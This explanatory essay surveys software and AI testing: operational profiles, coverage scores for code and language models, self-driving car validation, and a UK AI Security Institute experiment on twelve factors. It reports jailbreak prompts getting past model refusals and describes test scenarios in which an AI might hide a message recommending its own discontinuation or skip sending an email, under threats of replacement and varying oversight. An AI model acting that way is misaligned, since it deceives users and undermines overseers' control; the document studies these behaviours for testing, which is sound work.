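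The method depends on the accuracy of the profile. Chen and colleagues point out that a new product has no record of use, that usage changes and that different customers use the same software differently. They quote the testing author Boris Beizer, who argued that without a rational basis for predicting users' behaviour, the result "isn't even random testing, it's arbitrary testing". A profile is especially hard to write for a general-purpose language model. Fone Follower had eleven operations, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot to do, and their requests may change as soon as a better model arrives.

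### More failures found, a worse program delivered

Both detection formulas measure the chance of finding at least one failure. Developers who repair what they find care more about how often the program will fail afterwards. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing methods by that later failure rate. It distinguishes debug testing, in which testers look for failures where they expect them, from operational testing, which draws inputs from the operational profile.

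In their model, a program has several failure regions, each a set of inputs that a single repair would put right. Region *i* causes failures in use at rate qᵢ, and a single debug test hits it with probability dᵢ. If the debug tests all come from one distribution, the expected failure rate after *T* tests and the resulting repairs is

q₁(1 − d₁)ᵀ + q₂(1 − d₂)ᵀ + …

Each region contributes its failure rate times the chance that every test missed it. In operational testing, dᵢ equals qᵢ, so the tests are most likely to find the failures that occur most often in use.

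Suppose a program has two problems, one that causes a failure once in 100 uses and another that causes one once in 100,000. A debug tester suspects the small part of the program that contains the rarer problem, where one input in ten fails, and runs 50 of 100 tests there. The debug tester has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one failure, against 63% for 100 operational tests. But only the other 50 tests can reach the common problem, so debug testing misses it 60% of the time, compared with 37% for operational testing. After repairs, the expected failure rate is about 0.6% with debug testing and 0.37% with operational testing.

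When software has many such minor problems, a team can keep finding and repairing failures while users see almost no improvement. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

Frankl and colleagues also constructed a case that favours debug testing. It has 20 failure regions, one of them ten times as serious as each of the others, and the debug tester is good at finding only that one. After 400 tests, operational testing is more likely to have found a failure (69% against 64%), but debug testing leaves a lower expected failure rate (0.226% against 0.250%). Debug testing loses this advantage after about 1,300 tests, and by 10,000 tests operational testing leaves the much lower rate (0.07% against 0.19%). Frankl and colleagues concede that the case looks contrived and that they had to adjust the numbers carefully to get even this small difference.

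Good judgment about where problems lie may not be enough to reach a reliability target either. In another of their examples, a program has one large failure region (1% of uses) and five small ones (0.1% each), and the target is a failure rate of 1% or less. Reaching it requires finding and fixing either the large region or all five small ones. Six debug tests, one for each region, have a 50% chance of finding each small region and a 1% chance of finding the large one. They find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six operational tests. Yet the debug tests reach the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the operational tests.

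Debug testing is still needed, because once failures are very rare in use, operational tests almost never trigger one, and only deliberate searching offers hope of further improvement. Frankl and colleagues also measure a failure's importance only by its frequency, which is a serious limitation for safety. Hamlet and Taylor criticise partition testing but still regard it as the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare to appear by chance.

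But a successful search doesn't show how reliable the program has become. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that it takes about 4.6 million operational tests without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Running one test in each of 100 classes without a failure only supports an upper bound of about 1 in 25 on the failure rate, even when testing by class is about as good as random testing.

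### Assumptions that language models strain

The detection formulas assume independent tests and a grader that detects every failure. They still work for a model that responds differently from run to run if θ is the chance that a random input fails on a single run. They can also be adjusted for a grader that misses failures at random. If it misses a fifth of them, the 9.5% in the two-class example falls to 7.7%. But if the grader always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

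Hamlet and Taylor thought large-scale random testing was impractical for most programs because nobody could automatically judge so many outputs. Language models can now do the judging, which removes much of that obstacle but makes the kinds of failure they miss more important.

Proportional allocation also requires classes that don't overlap and whose shares of use are known. But a single email can both complain about the assistant and announce its replacement. Hamlet and Taylor handle overlaps by making each one its own class, but this multiplies the classes and leaves many too rare to receive even one test.

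All of these comparisons assume that an input that causes a failure in use would also cause one in a test. This may not hold for a model that recognises tests. Realistic inputs may also have to be very long. Frankl and colleagues treat an interactive program's whole session, from a fresh start, as a single input. For an AI agent, that input includes everything it has read and done since the session began. An accurate operational profile therefore needs the frequencies of whole sessions, which are much harder to estimate than those of individual messages.

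The delivered-reliability results depend on the strongest assumptions. In Frankl and colleagues' model, an input gives the same result every time, and each repair removes exactly one failure region without creating new failures. They acknowledge that repairs to ordinary software don't always work this way. Developers often respond to a language model's failures by training it further, which changes weights it also uses for many other inputs. The model may still fail occasionally on the inputs that prompted the repair, and may start to fail on others it used to handle well. Its developers therefore have to measure the failure rate again on fresh inputs, because they can't calculate it by subtracting the failures they meant to fix.

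## Coverage scores for code, neural networks and language models

In partition testing, the tester has to devise the classes. With code, the program's lines and branches can serve as the classes, and a tool can count how many of them the tests reach. Researchers have since tried to do the same with the internal parts of neural networks and language models. A coverage score is useful mainly if test suites that score higher also find more failures.

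### Statement and branch coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that a test suite runs. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of its branches that the tests take. Suppose the email assistant's software contains the rule "if the user is away, archive newsletters". One test with the user away runs every statement in that rule but takes only one of its two branches.

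Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage. Tests can't reveal a fault in code they never run, but they can also miss a fault in code they do run, either because the faulty line doesn't produce a wrong result in that test or because nobody checks the result.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites, each from one program's own tests, in sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on. To measure fault detection, they used a tool that makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition. A suite detects one of these "mutants" if at least one test in the suite fails on it.

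Coverage predicted the ranking of the suites well when suite size was ignored. Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.79 and 0.95 for the five programs. But larger suites both run more code and detect more mutants. Among suites of equal size, the correlation always fell, usually to a low or moderate level. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

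With suite size fixed, coverage correlated moderately with the share of all mutants that a suite detected, but only weakly with the share it detected among mutants in the code it ran. Coverage was therefore a better guide to how much code the tests reached than to how thoroughly they checked it. A much stricter measure, which requires tests to cover every combination of the conditions in each decision, ranked the suites almost exactly as statement coverage did. US aviation rules require a similar measure for the most critical aircraft software.

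### Is it fair to hold suite size fixed?

Holmes later joined a team that disputed this method. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, point out that developers add tests to exercise something new, not to reach a set number such as 30, and the suite grows as a result. Because size and coverage rise together, holding one constant weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, whichever of them is the cause.

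They also found a statistical problem in a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which applied the fixed-size design to real faults. Of the 6,068 tests available for one of those faults, 23 detect it. A random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23 and so detecting the fault, which leaves little variation between suites of that size for any score to predict.

In their own experiment, on 231 real faults in Java projects, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues built suites by adding a test only if it raised coverage. These suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. But when the team reduced fault-detecting suites to smaller ones with full coverage, many no longer detected the fault. Coverage therefore seems useful for choosing which test to add next while some code remains untested, but it seems to be a poor measure of how well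 a finished suite detects faults.

*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes a study by Kochhar and colleagues of 100 open-source Java projects, which found no significant link between a project's coverage and the number of bugs after release. The comparison could hide a real benefit of coverage, because popular projects may test more and also attract more bug reports.

Language models now write many software tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the earlier analyses on more than 100,000 tests from 11 models. Suite size hardly mattered. Models whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more mutants on average, with a correlation of 0.82 across 13 model settings. Among suites from the same model, coverage only weakly predicted mutant detection.

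Coverage became an unreliable guide to bug detection when Zhao and colleagues gave the models code that already contained a bug and counted how many of the models' test suites exposed it. A test written from faulty code can have the faulty output as its expected result, so it covers the faulty line but still passes.

Scores can also bunch near the top. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most suites ran close to 100% of the lines, and the correlation between line coverage and the share of mutants detected was only 0.11.

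### Neuron coverage

The code that runs a neural network performs much the same steps on every input, so a few inputs can execute nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its learned weights, which statement coverage ignores. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed a measure based on neurons, the small units that make up a network. Each neuron produces a number for each input, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that ordinary tests left a lot unexplored.

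The neuron coverage score depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. A high score can also be very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%.

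Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage improves test suites. They took two standard methods of altering images so that a network makes mistakes, and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks and calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and success at causing mistakes. Only two were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

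*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier studies seemed more promising probably because they had searched directly for inputs that cause errors.

Later scores were designed to measure more than whether a neuron's output crosses a threshold. One from 2023, called Neural Coverage, rises as the neurons' outputs become more spread out. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with values of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The score also has no maximum, so it can't be a percentage.

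### Harmful prompts and a model's internal states

Many of these scores are impractical for language models because they depend on each neuron's behaviour across all the training data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for just 8,000 queries. They identified five scores that remain feasible, including neuron coverage and a version of Neural Coverage, and examined how jailbreaks affected them.

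They first gave Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, 200 queries of each of four types: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests of a kind the model refuses, and harmful requests altered to get past the refusal. They then grouped the queries by the model's internal state at several layers. The ordinary questions and their paraphrases were grouped together at each of these layers. The two kinds of harmful request formed one group in an early layer but separate groups in the last.

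Using such differences, Zhou and colleagues built a detector that distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary queries with an average accuracy of about 94%. This could help a company block attacks, but it doesn't show that coverage scores are useful for judging test suites. The detector could work even if suites that activate more neurons find no more failures.

### RACC: counting only safety-related features

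Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neural activity has nothing to do with safety, so counting all of it adds noise. Their method has three stages:

1. They give the model 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over categories of harm, and record its internal states in the middle layers. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most, reduces each state to 64 numbers. They treat each of the 64 directions as a safety concept.
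2. They run the test suite's prompts through the model and measure how far each one lies along each direction.
3. They calculate six coverage scores from these measurements.

Three of the scores treat the directions separately. They measure the share of directions that at least one prompt activates strongly, the share that rank among the top two for some prompt, and the share of intensity levels that the prompts reach. The fourth is the share of the 2,016 pairs of directions that some prompt activates together. It resembles 2-way coverage but ignores pairs in which either direction is inactive. The last two scores are based on 32 clusters of the original 100 prompts. They count how many clusters the test suite reaches and how many it reaches near the edges.

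The method doesn't guarantee that a direction matches a concept a person would recognise. Harmful prompts differ in length and phrasing as well as topic, and a direction may reflect any of these differences.

Wei and colleagues tested the scores on versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from SorryBench, which has over 400 harmful prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic, which has thousands in ten. They started with a plain suite and added the same number of prompts of one kind or another. The table gives the average change in the six RACC scores and in the five neuron-level scores.

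| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-level, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron-level scores most and hardly changed the RACC score. RACC separated successful jailbreaks from other harmful prompts less well. For Vicuna on SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised the RACC score by 7.63% and other harmful prompts raised it by 7.62%. More varied suites did get higher RACC scores. Suites of 100 prompts drawn from ten categories of harm scored 52% higher than suites of the same size drawn from two, while the neuron-level scores differed by only 1%.

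These comparisons rely on the team's own view of which suites should score higher. Kim and colleagues criticise the original evaluation of Neural Coverage for a similar assumption. A more informative test is whether following the score leads testers to the system's failures sooner. Wei and colleagues assembled a pool of attack prompts, 70% of them unsuccessful, and used each score to decide which batches to pick first. The first half of the batches picked using RACC contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, depending on which of its scores they used, compared with 89 for the neuron-level scores.

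That advantage is real, but the neuron-level scores are a weak baseline. In another task, half the pool consisted of paraphrases and harmless prompts, so random choice would have averaged 50% useful prompts. On SorryBench, 25% of the prompts that the neuron-level scores picked first were useful, compared with 70% for RACC. RACC also reached more categories of harm in the attack task (37 or 38, against 33), but a tester with category labels could spread their selection across categories without looking inside the model.

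### Ranking suites and estimating failures

RACC can help a developer choose between two suites for the same model, or find prompts that add something new to an existing suite. It can't show which of two models was tested more thoroughly, because the directions come from each model's own internal states. The plain SorryBench suites activated 99% of the directions in Qwen and 49% in Llama. In Qwen they also activated nearly every pair, so a better suite could hardly score higher on that measure.

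The score also depends on the 100 prompts that define the directions. When Wei and colleagues took those prompts from two categories of harm, suites from other categories scored 25% lower than suites of the same size from those two. If the original prompts leave out some kind of harm, testers who rely on the score have little reason to add it, much as testers using the 81 email scenarios had no reason to try a long thread. RACC also doesn't measure which sequences of tools an agent has used. SafeAudit, described in a later section, tries to cover those sequences.

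None of these scores provides a failure rate. RACC is computed from the model's internal response to each prompt and doesn't include a grader's judgement of whether the reply was safe. A direction counts as covered once a single prompt activates it, regardless of how often users send such prompts. Harmless prompts add almost nothing to the score by design, although they make up most real use. An assistant can still handle them unsafely, for instance by losing someone's mail.

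## Self-driving cars: road miles and catalogues of traffic scenarios

Companies that build self-driving cars have used both ways of choosing tests. They have driven cars through ordinary traffic, which samples situations as they occur, and built catalogues of dangerous situations to run in simulators and on test tracks. They can also compare the results with crashes on public roads, which few other testers of AI systems can do.

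### How many miles would be enough?

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The calculation behind the rule of three gives the number of death-free miles, *n*, needed for 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher than the human rate of *F* deaths per mile:

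*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

Even 275 million miles is a best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the rate to within 20%, or to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate:

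| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than the human rate (with an 80% chance of success if it is) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

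A larger fleet would cover the distance faster. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But putting that many cars of unproven safety on public roads would amount to releasing them. The miles also count fully only for the software that drove them, and developers keep changing that software. Kalra and Paddock therefore concluded that driving alone could not prove safety before release, and that some uncertainty would remain even with simulations and scenario tests.

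A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so a more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. The objection is fair, but the contributor accepts that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence the earlier evidence could justify. Much of that evidence comes from scenario catalogues.

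### Writing traffic down

PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving, introduced a widely used way to describe traffic situations. As *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) explains, it sorts the contents of a scenario into six layers:

1. the road
2. traffic infrastructure, such as signs
3. temporary changes to either of these, such as roadworks
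4. objects, including cars and animals
5. weather and light
6. digital information, such as available communication networks

*6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, 2020) extended the model to cities. The layers help testers think of factors, but most factors in traffic are quantities, with no natural list of settings. PEGASUS researchers therefore describe scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car cuts in from the right". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range or a probability distribution, for example a gap of 5 to 40 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so a simulator can run it. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) points out that the number of scenarios grows as the description becomes more concrete. With five parameters and ten values for each, one functional scenario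 yields 100,000 concrete ones.

Developers limit the catalogue to the operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to drive. When Waymo prepared to carry passengers without a human driver in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, the domain excluded tunnels, roundabouts and roads with speed limits above 30 miles an hour, so testers could leave those out. It included light-rail crossings, which Waymo's earlier service in the Phoenix suburbs had not needed to handle. Unlike an operational profile, an operational design domain doesn't specify how often the car will meet each condition.

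Nobody can prove that a catalogue of traffic scenarios is complete, so developers make the case for completeness in stages. They combine types of road user, manoeuvre and road feature, then remove combinations that fall outside the car's operating domain or can't lead to a conflict. Then they check the list against crash records and what their own cars encounter on the road.

### Waymo's collision tests

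In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe how Waymo followed these steps for San Francisco and Phoenix. Every scenario starts with a surprising action by another road user, such as a driver running a red light, and tests whether the Waymo car can avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

The team started from the scenarios for the suburban service and also drew on national crash databases, recordings of human crashes and near-crashes, and logs from Waymo's own cars. The logs showed, for example, that crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than in the suburbs, so the team added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd into the road. It staged many scenarios on a closed track, recorded the sensor data and used the recordings to test new software in simulation. For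 scenarios too dangerous or impractical to stage, it simulated the sensor data as well.

The catalogue had over 13,000 scenarios, still a small selection of the possible ones. For example, Kusano and colleagues expect a car pulling out of a driveway to lead to the same outcome on a road with two lanes in each direction as on one with five, so they don't test every number of lanes. They do vary whether parked cars hide the driveway. Partition testing relies on the same kind of judgment about which inputs a system will handle alike.

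Some collisions are unavoidable, so Waymo needed a standard for what a good driver could have prevented. It built a computer model called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict) of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. The model's reaction times come from data on human drivers who were looking at the road. The simulated driver can brake, swerve left or swerve right, and Waymo uses whichever response works best. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human driver is always this attentive.

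They sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, the software had to do at least as well as the reference driver on both collisions and events likely to cause serious injury. It also had to do so across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The software met these criteria, which still allowed it to do worse than the reference driver in individual scenarios if it made up for them elsewhere in the group.

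Waymo also ran the comparison on reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, which The Robot Report dates to 2008–2017. The reference driver avoided 62.5% of them and the Waymo software 75%, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its autonomous cars may be superhumanly safe*. In *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), the safety researcher Philip Koopman called this promising but incomplete evidence of safety, because a car that avoids the crashes humans have may still make mistakes that a human wouldn't.

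The 13,000 scenarios don't answer Koopman's objection, because in all of them someone other than the Waymo car creates the dangerous situation. They also exclude sensor failures, which Waymo covers with other tests. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the results can't be turned into a crash rate, which Kusano and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate.

### A quarter of the events were missing

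Kusano and colleagues then checked the catalogue against road driving. Test drivers had sometimes taken control from the software, and Waymo simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. The team reviewed 419 of the resulting simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. The catalogue did not cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that nobody had thought to include.

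In effect, the team used a sample to measure the gaps in an enumeration. Counting combinations could not have produced the 25% figure, because the missing events were not among the combinations. The figure may be too high for conflicts in general, because the sample contains only cases in which the software would have crashed, and engineers may be less likely to have fixed problems that no scenario tested. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events it had found, but measuring the remaining gaps would take a new sample.

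### Making dangerous encounters more common

Simulated cars can drive many more miles than real ones, but in realistic traffic nearly all of those miles are uneventful. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) presents a method for skipping most of the uneventful miles and still estimating the crash rate.

In Feng and colleagues' simulator, the surrounding cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At chosen moments, one of them is more likely than a human driver to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in sharply. A neural network sets that probability. Feng's team trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and discarded data from moments when no crash was possible. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained on all the data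 learned nothing useful.

The team then corrects for the extra danger. If a sequence of moves is 100 times more common in the simulator than in real traffic, a crash that follows it counts as one hundredth of a crash. A later section explains this kind of weighting.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car under test crashed about once in 6 million runs of 400 metres in normal traffic, and once in about 310 runs in the dangerous traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave matching crash rates. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs in the dangerous traffic and 190 million in normal traffic, a difference of a factor of about 2,100. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while its software reacted to simulated traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that normal traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million.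 They report that the method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

Those run counts don't include the simulation needed to train the network. The estimate also depends on how well the simulated traffic matches real traffic, and it includes only crashes the simulator can produce. Feng and colleagues varied mainly the road layout and the moving vehicles, two of the six layers. A car that fails in fog or at unusual roadworks could therefore get an excellent score.

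### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows the reductions Waymo reports, with counts calculated from its figures. The intervals come from a simple calculation that treats crashes as independent and the human rate as exact.

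| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 rear-end collisions, while human drivers would have had 169. An earlier Waymo paper, *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type*, covers 56.7 million miles and reports a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%.

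This is strong evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers in the places where they operate. It doesn't answer RAND's question about deaths, because the most serious crash category combines deaths with serious injuries. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Its cities also have little snow. The human figures need adjusting because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo also can't yet adjust for the time of day.

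The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. IIHS explains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies have to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

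The road record fits the earlier scenario results, but it can't show how much the catalogue contributed, because Waymo also relied on replays of recorded driving, hazard analysis and hardware tests before release.

### What the United Nations rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

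The rules require simulation, track tests and real-world tests as evidence for that argument, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Manufacturers that use simulation must show that it is credible. All manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after release, and the draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* requires them to report critical and significant occurrences.

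According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach doesn't treat a fixed catalogue as complete, and it uses evidence that only large fleets can provide. But it leaves the authorities to judge whether a manufacturer's argument is good enough, which is harder than checking a score.

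### Why language models are harder to test this way

Requests in ordinary language have no physical limits like those on speed, distance and visibility in driving. A company can also keep its cars off snowy roads until it has tested them there, while a general-purpose chatbot accepts requests on almost any subject. Some chatbot users work hard to get a harmful answer, whereas most road users aren't trying to make a self-driving car crash.

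Driving also has an agreed measure of harm. Everyone counts a collision as a failure, and decades of records show how often human drivers have one. Waymo still had to choose some thresholds, such as counting a collision with an adult pedestrian as serious if the chance of severe injury is at least 10%. With the email assistant, graders may disagree about what counts as suppressing an email, and there is no established human rate for comparison. Suppressed emails are also harder to detect than serious crashes, because a user may never learn that an email has disappeared.

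Feng and colleagues' correction requires the probability of each move in normal traffic, which they could estimate from recordings of many drivers making similar moves. Long conversations vary far more, so their probabilities are harder to estimate, and a language model may also detect that it is being tested.

Large samples are easier to collect for language models than for self-driving cars. The email service that handles a million messages a day would reach 275 million in about nine months. Its developers could run a new model on stored messages before releasing it, though they would still have to judge the replies.

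## The UK AI Security Institute's twelve-factor experiment

A language model is cheap enough to run thousands of times, so a tester can list the factors in a situation and then draw combinations of their settings at random. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tried this in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). The study varied twelve factors in eleven test environments and ran 23 language models a total of 628,653 times. The researchers preregistered the study by publishing their questions and planned analysis in advance, and they list the few places where they departed from the plan.

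The study partly responds to criticism from within the same institute. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want, and compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers emphasised striking moments, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without checking how often such signs would occur by chance. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming studies also rely on anecdotes and lack proper control conditions. They add that contrived stories reveal little about how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The twelve-factor experiment supplies the missing controls by varying the factors independently, but its stories can still be contrived.

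### Two environments and twelve factors

Each environment gives the model a chance to act on its own in a way that violates norms or people's intentions. Järviniemi and colleagues call this behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because it often has innocent explanations.

One environment closely resembles the email assistant. An AI sorts a chief executive's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and can hide those it considers unimportant. One message recommends discontinuing the AI, and the researchers test whether the AI hides it. In another environment, an assistant sends emails for an employee. A colleague has just announced which computer chips the company will buy, and the employee asks the assistant to email an objection before the company places the order. The unsanctioned behaviour is failing to send the email.

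GPT-5 graded the runs using a written description of the unsanctioned behaviour in each environment. The team refined these descriptions until GPT-5's grades rarely differed from their own.

The table lists the twelve factors. Its last column gives the share of runs that used a factor's least common setting.

| Factor | Type | Settings | What varies | Rarest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | strategic | 2 | whether the AI's standing instructions include a goal | 11% |
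| Goal conflict | strategic | 2 | whether the company's people want something at odds with that goal | 25% |
| Threat | strategic | 3 | whether the AI faces replacement, another threat or none | 25% |
| Action oversight | strategic | 2 | whether a person will review the AI's actions | 25% |
| Action efficacy | strategic | 2 | whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything | 15% |
| Reasoning privacy | strategic | 8 | what the instructions say about who can read the AI's reasoning | 5% |
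| Anti-misalignment instruction | non-strategic | 5 | from "be creative" to a detailed ban on misaligned actions | 5% |
| Independence instruction | non-strategic | 5 | from acting alone to deferring to people | 5% |
| Reasoning instruction | non-strategic | 6 | how the AI should think about its task | 5% |
| Filler | non-strategic | 2 | how much irrelevant material surrounds the task | 20% |
| Date | non-strategic | 8 | when the scenario takes place | 12.5% |
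| Reasoning tag | non-strategic | 8 | the label that marks off the AI's written reasoning | 12.5% |

The strategic factors come from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to seek many of the same things, such as their own survival. If a model behaves this way, it should respond to changes in what it could gain or lose by acting against people. The non-strategic factors provide a comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the division between the two groups as a judgement call.

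### Millions of combinations, six basic scenarios

Multiplying the numbers of settings gives

The experiment's twelve factors can be combined in 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 6 × 2 × 8 × 8 = 7,372,800 ways.

This figure applies to the four environments that vary all twelve factors. The others keep one to three factors fixed. For example, the Slack environment doesn't vary the threat, which leaves 2,457,600 combinations.

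A covering array for these factors would need at least 64 tests to include every pair of settings (8 × 8) and at least 512 to include every triple (8 × 8 × 8). Järviniemi and colleagues instead chose each factor's setting independently at random. On average, they ran each model 2,485 times in each environment, enough to try about one in 3,000 of the possible combinations.

The 2,485 draws are still enough to cover most small combinations of settings. They have a better than 90% chance of including all 1,251 pairs of settings across the twelve factors. They also include about 95% of the 512 triples among the three eight-setting factors. That share would be about 99% if every setting were equally likely, but the team gave more weight to settings that they expected to provoke unsanctioned behaviour.

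The weighting matters more for some other triples. In the most cautious one, the instructions tell the AI that people monitor its reasoning, that it should defer to humans, and that it must avoid a detailed list of misaligned actions. Each of these settings appears in 5% of runs, so all three appear together in one run in 8,000. A set of average size, 2,485 runs, has only a 27% chance of including this triple. The number of runs varied widely, from 122 for one combination of model and environment to 9,844 for another. A set of 122 runs can cover fewer than a quarter of the 512 triples, whatever the weights.

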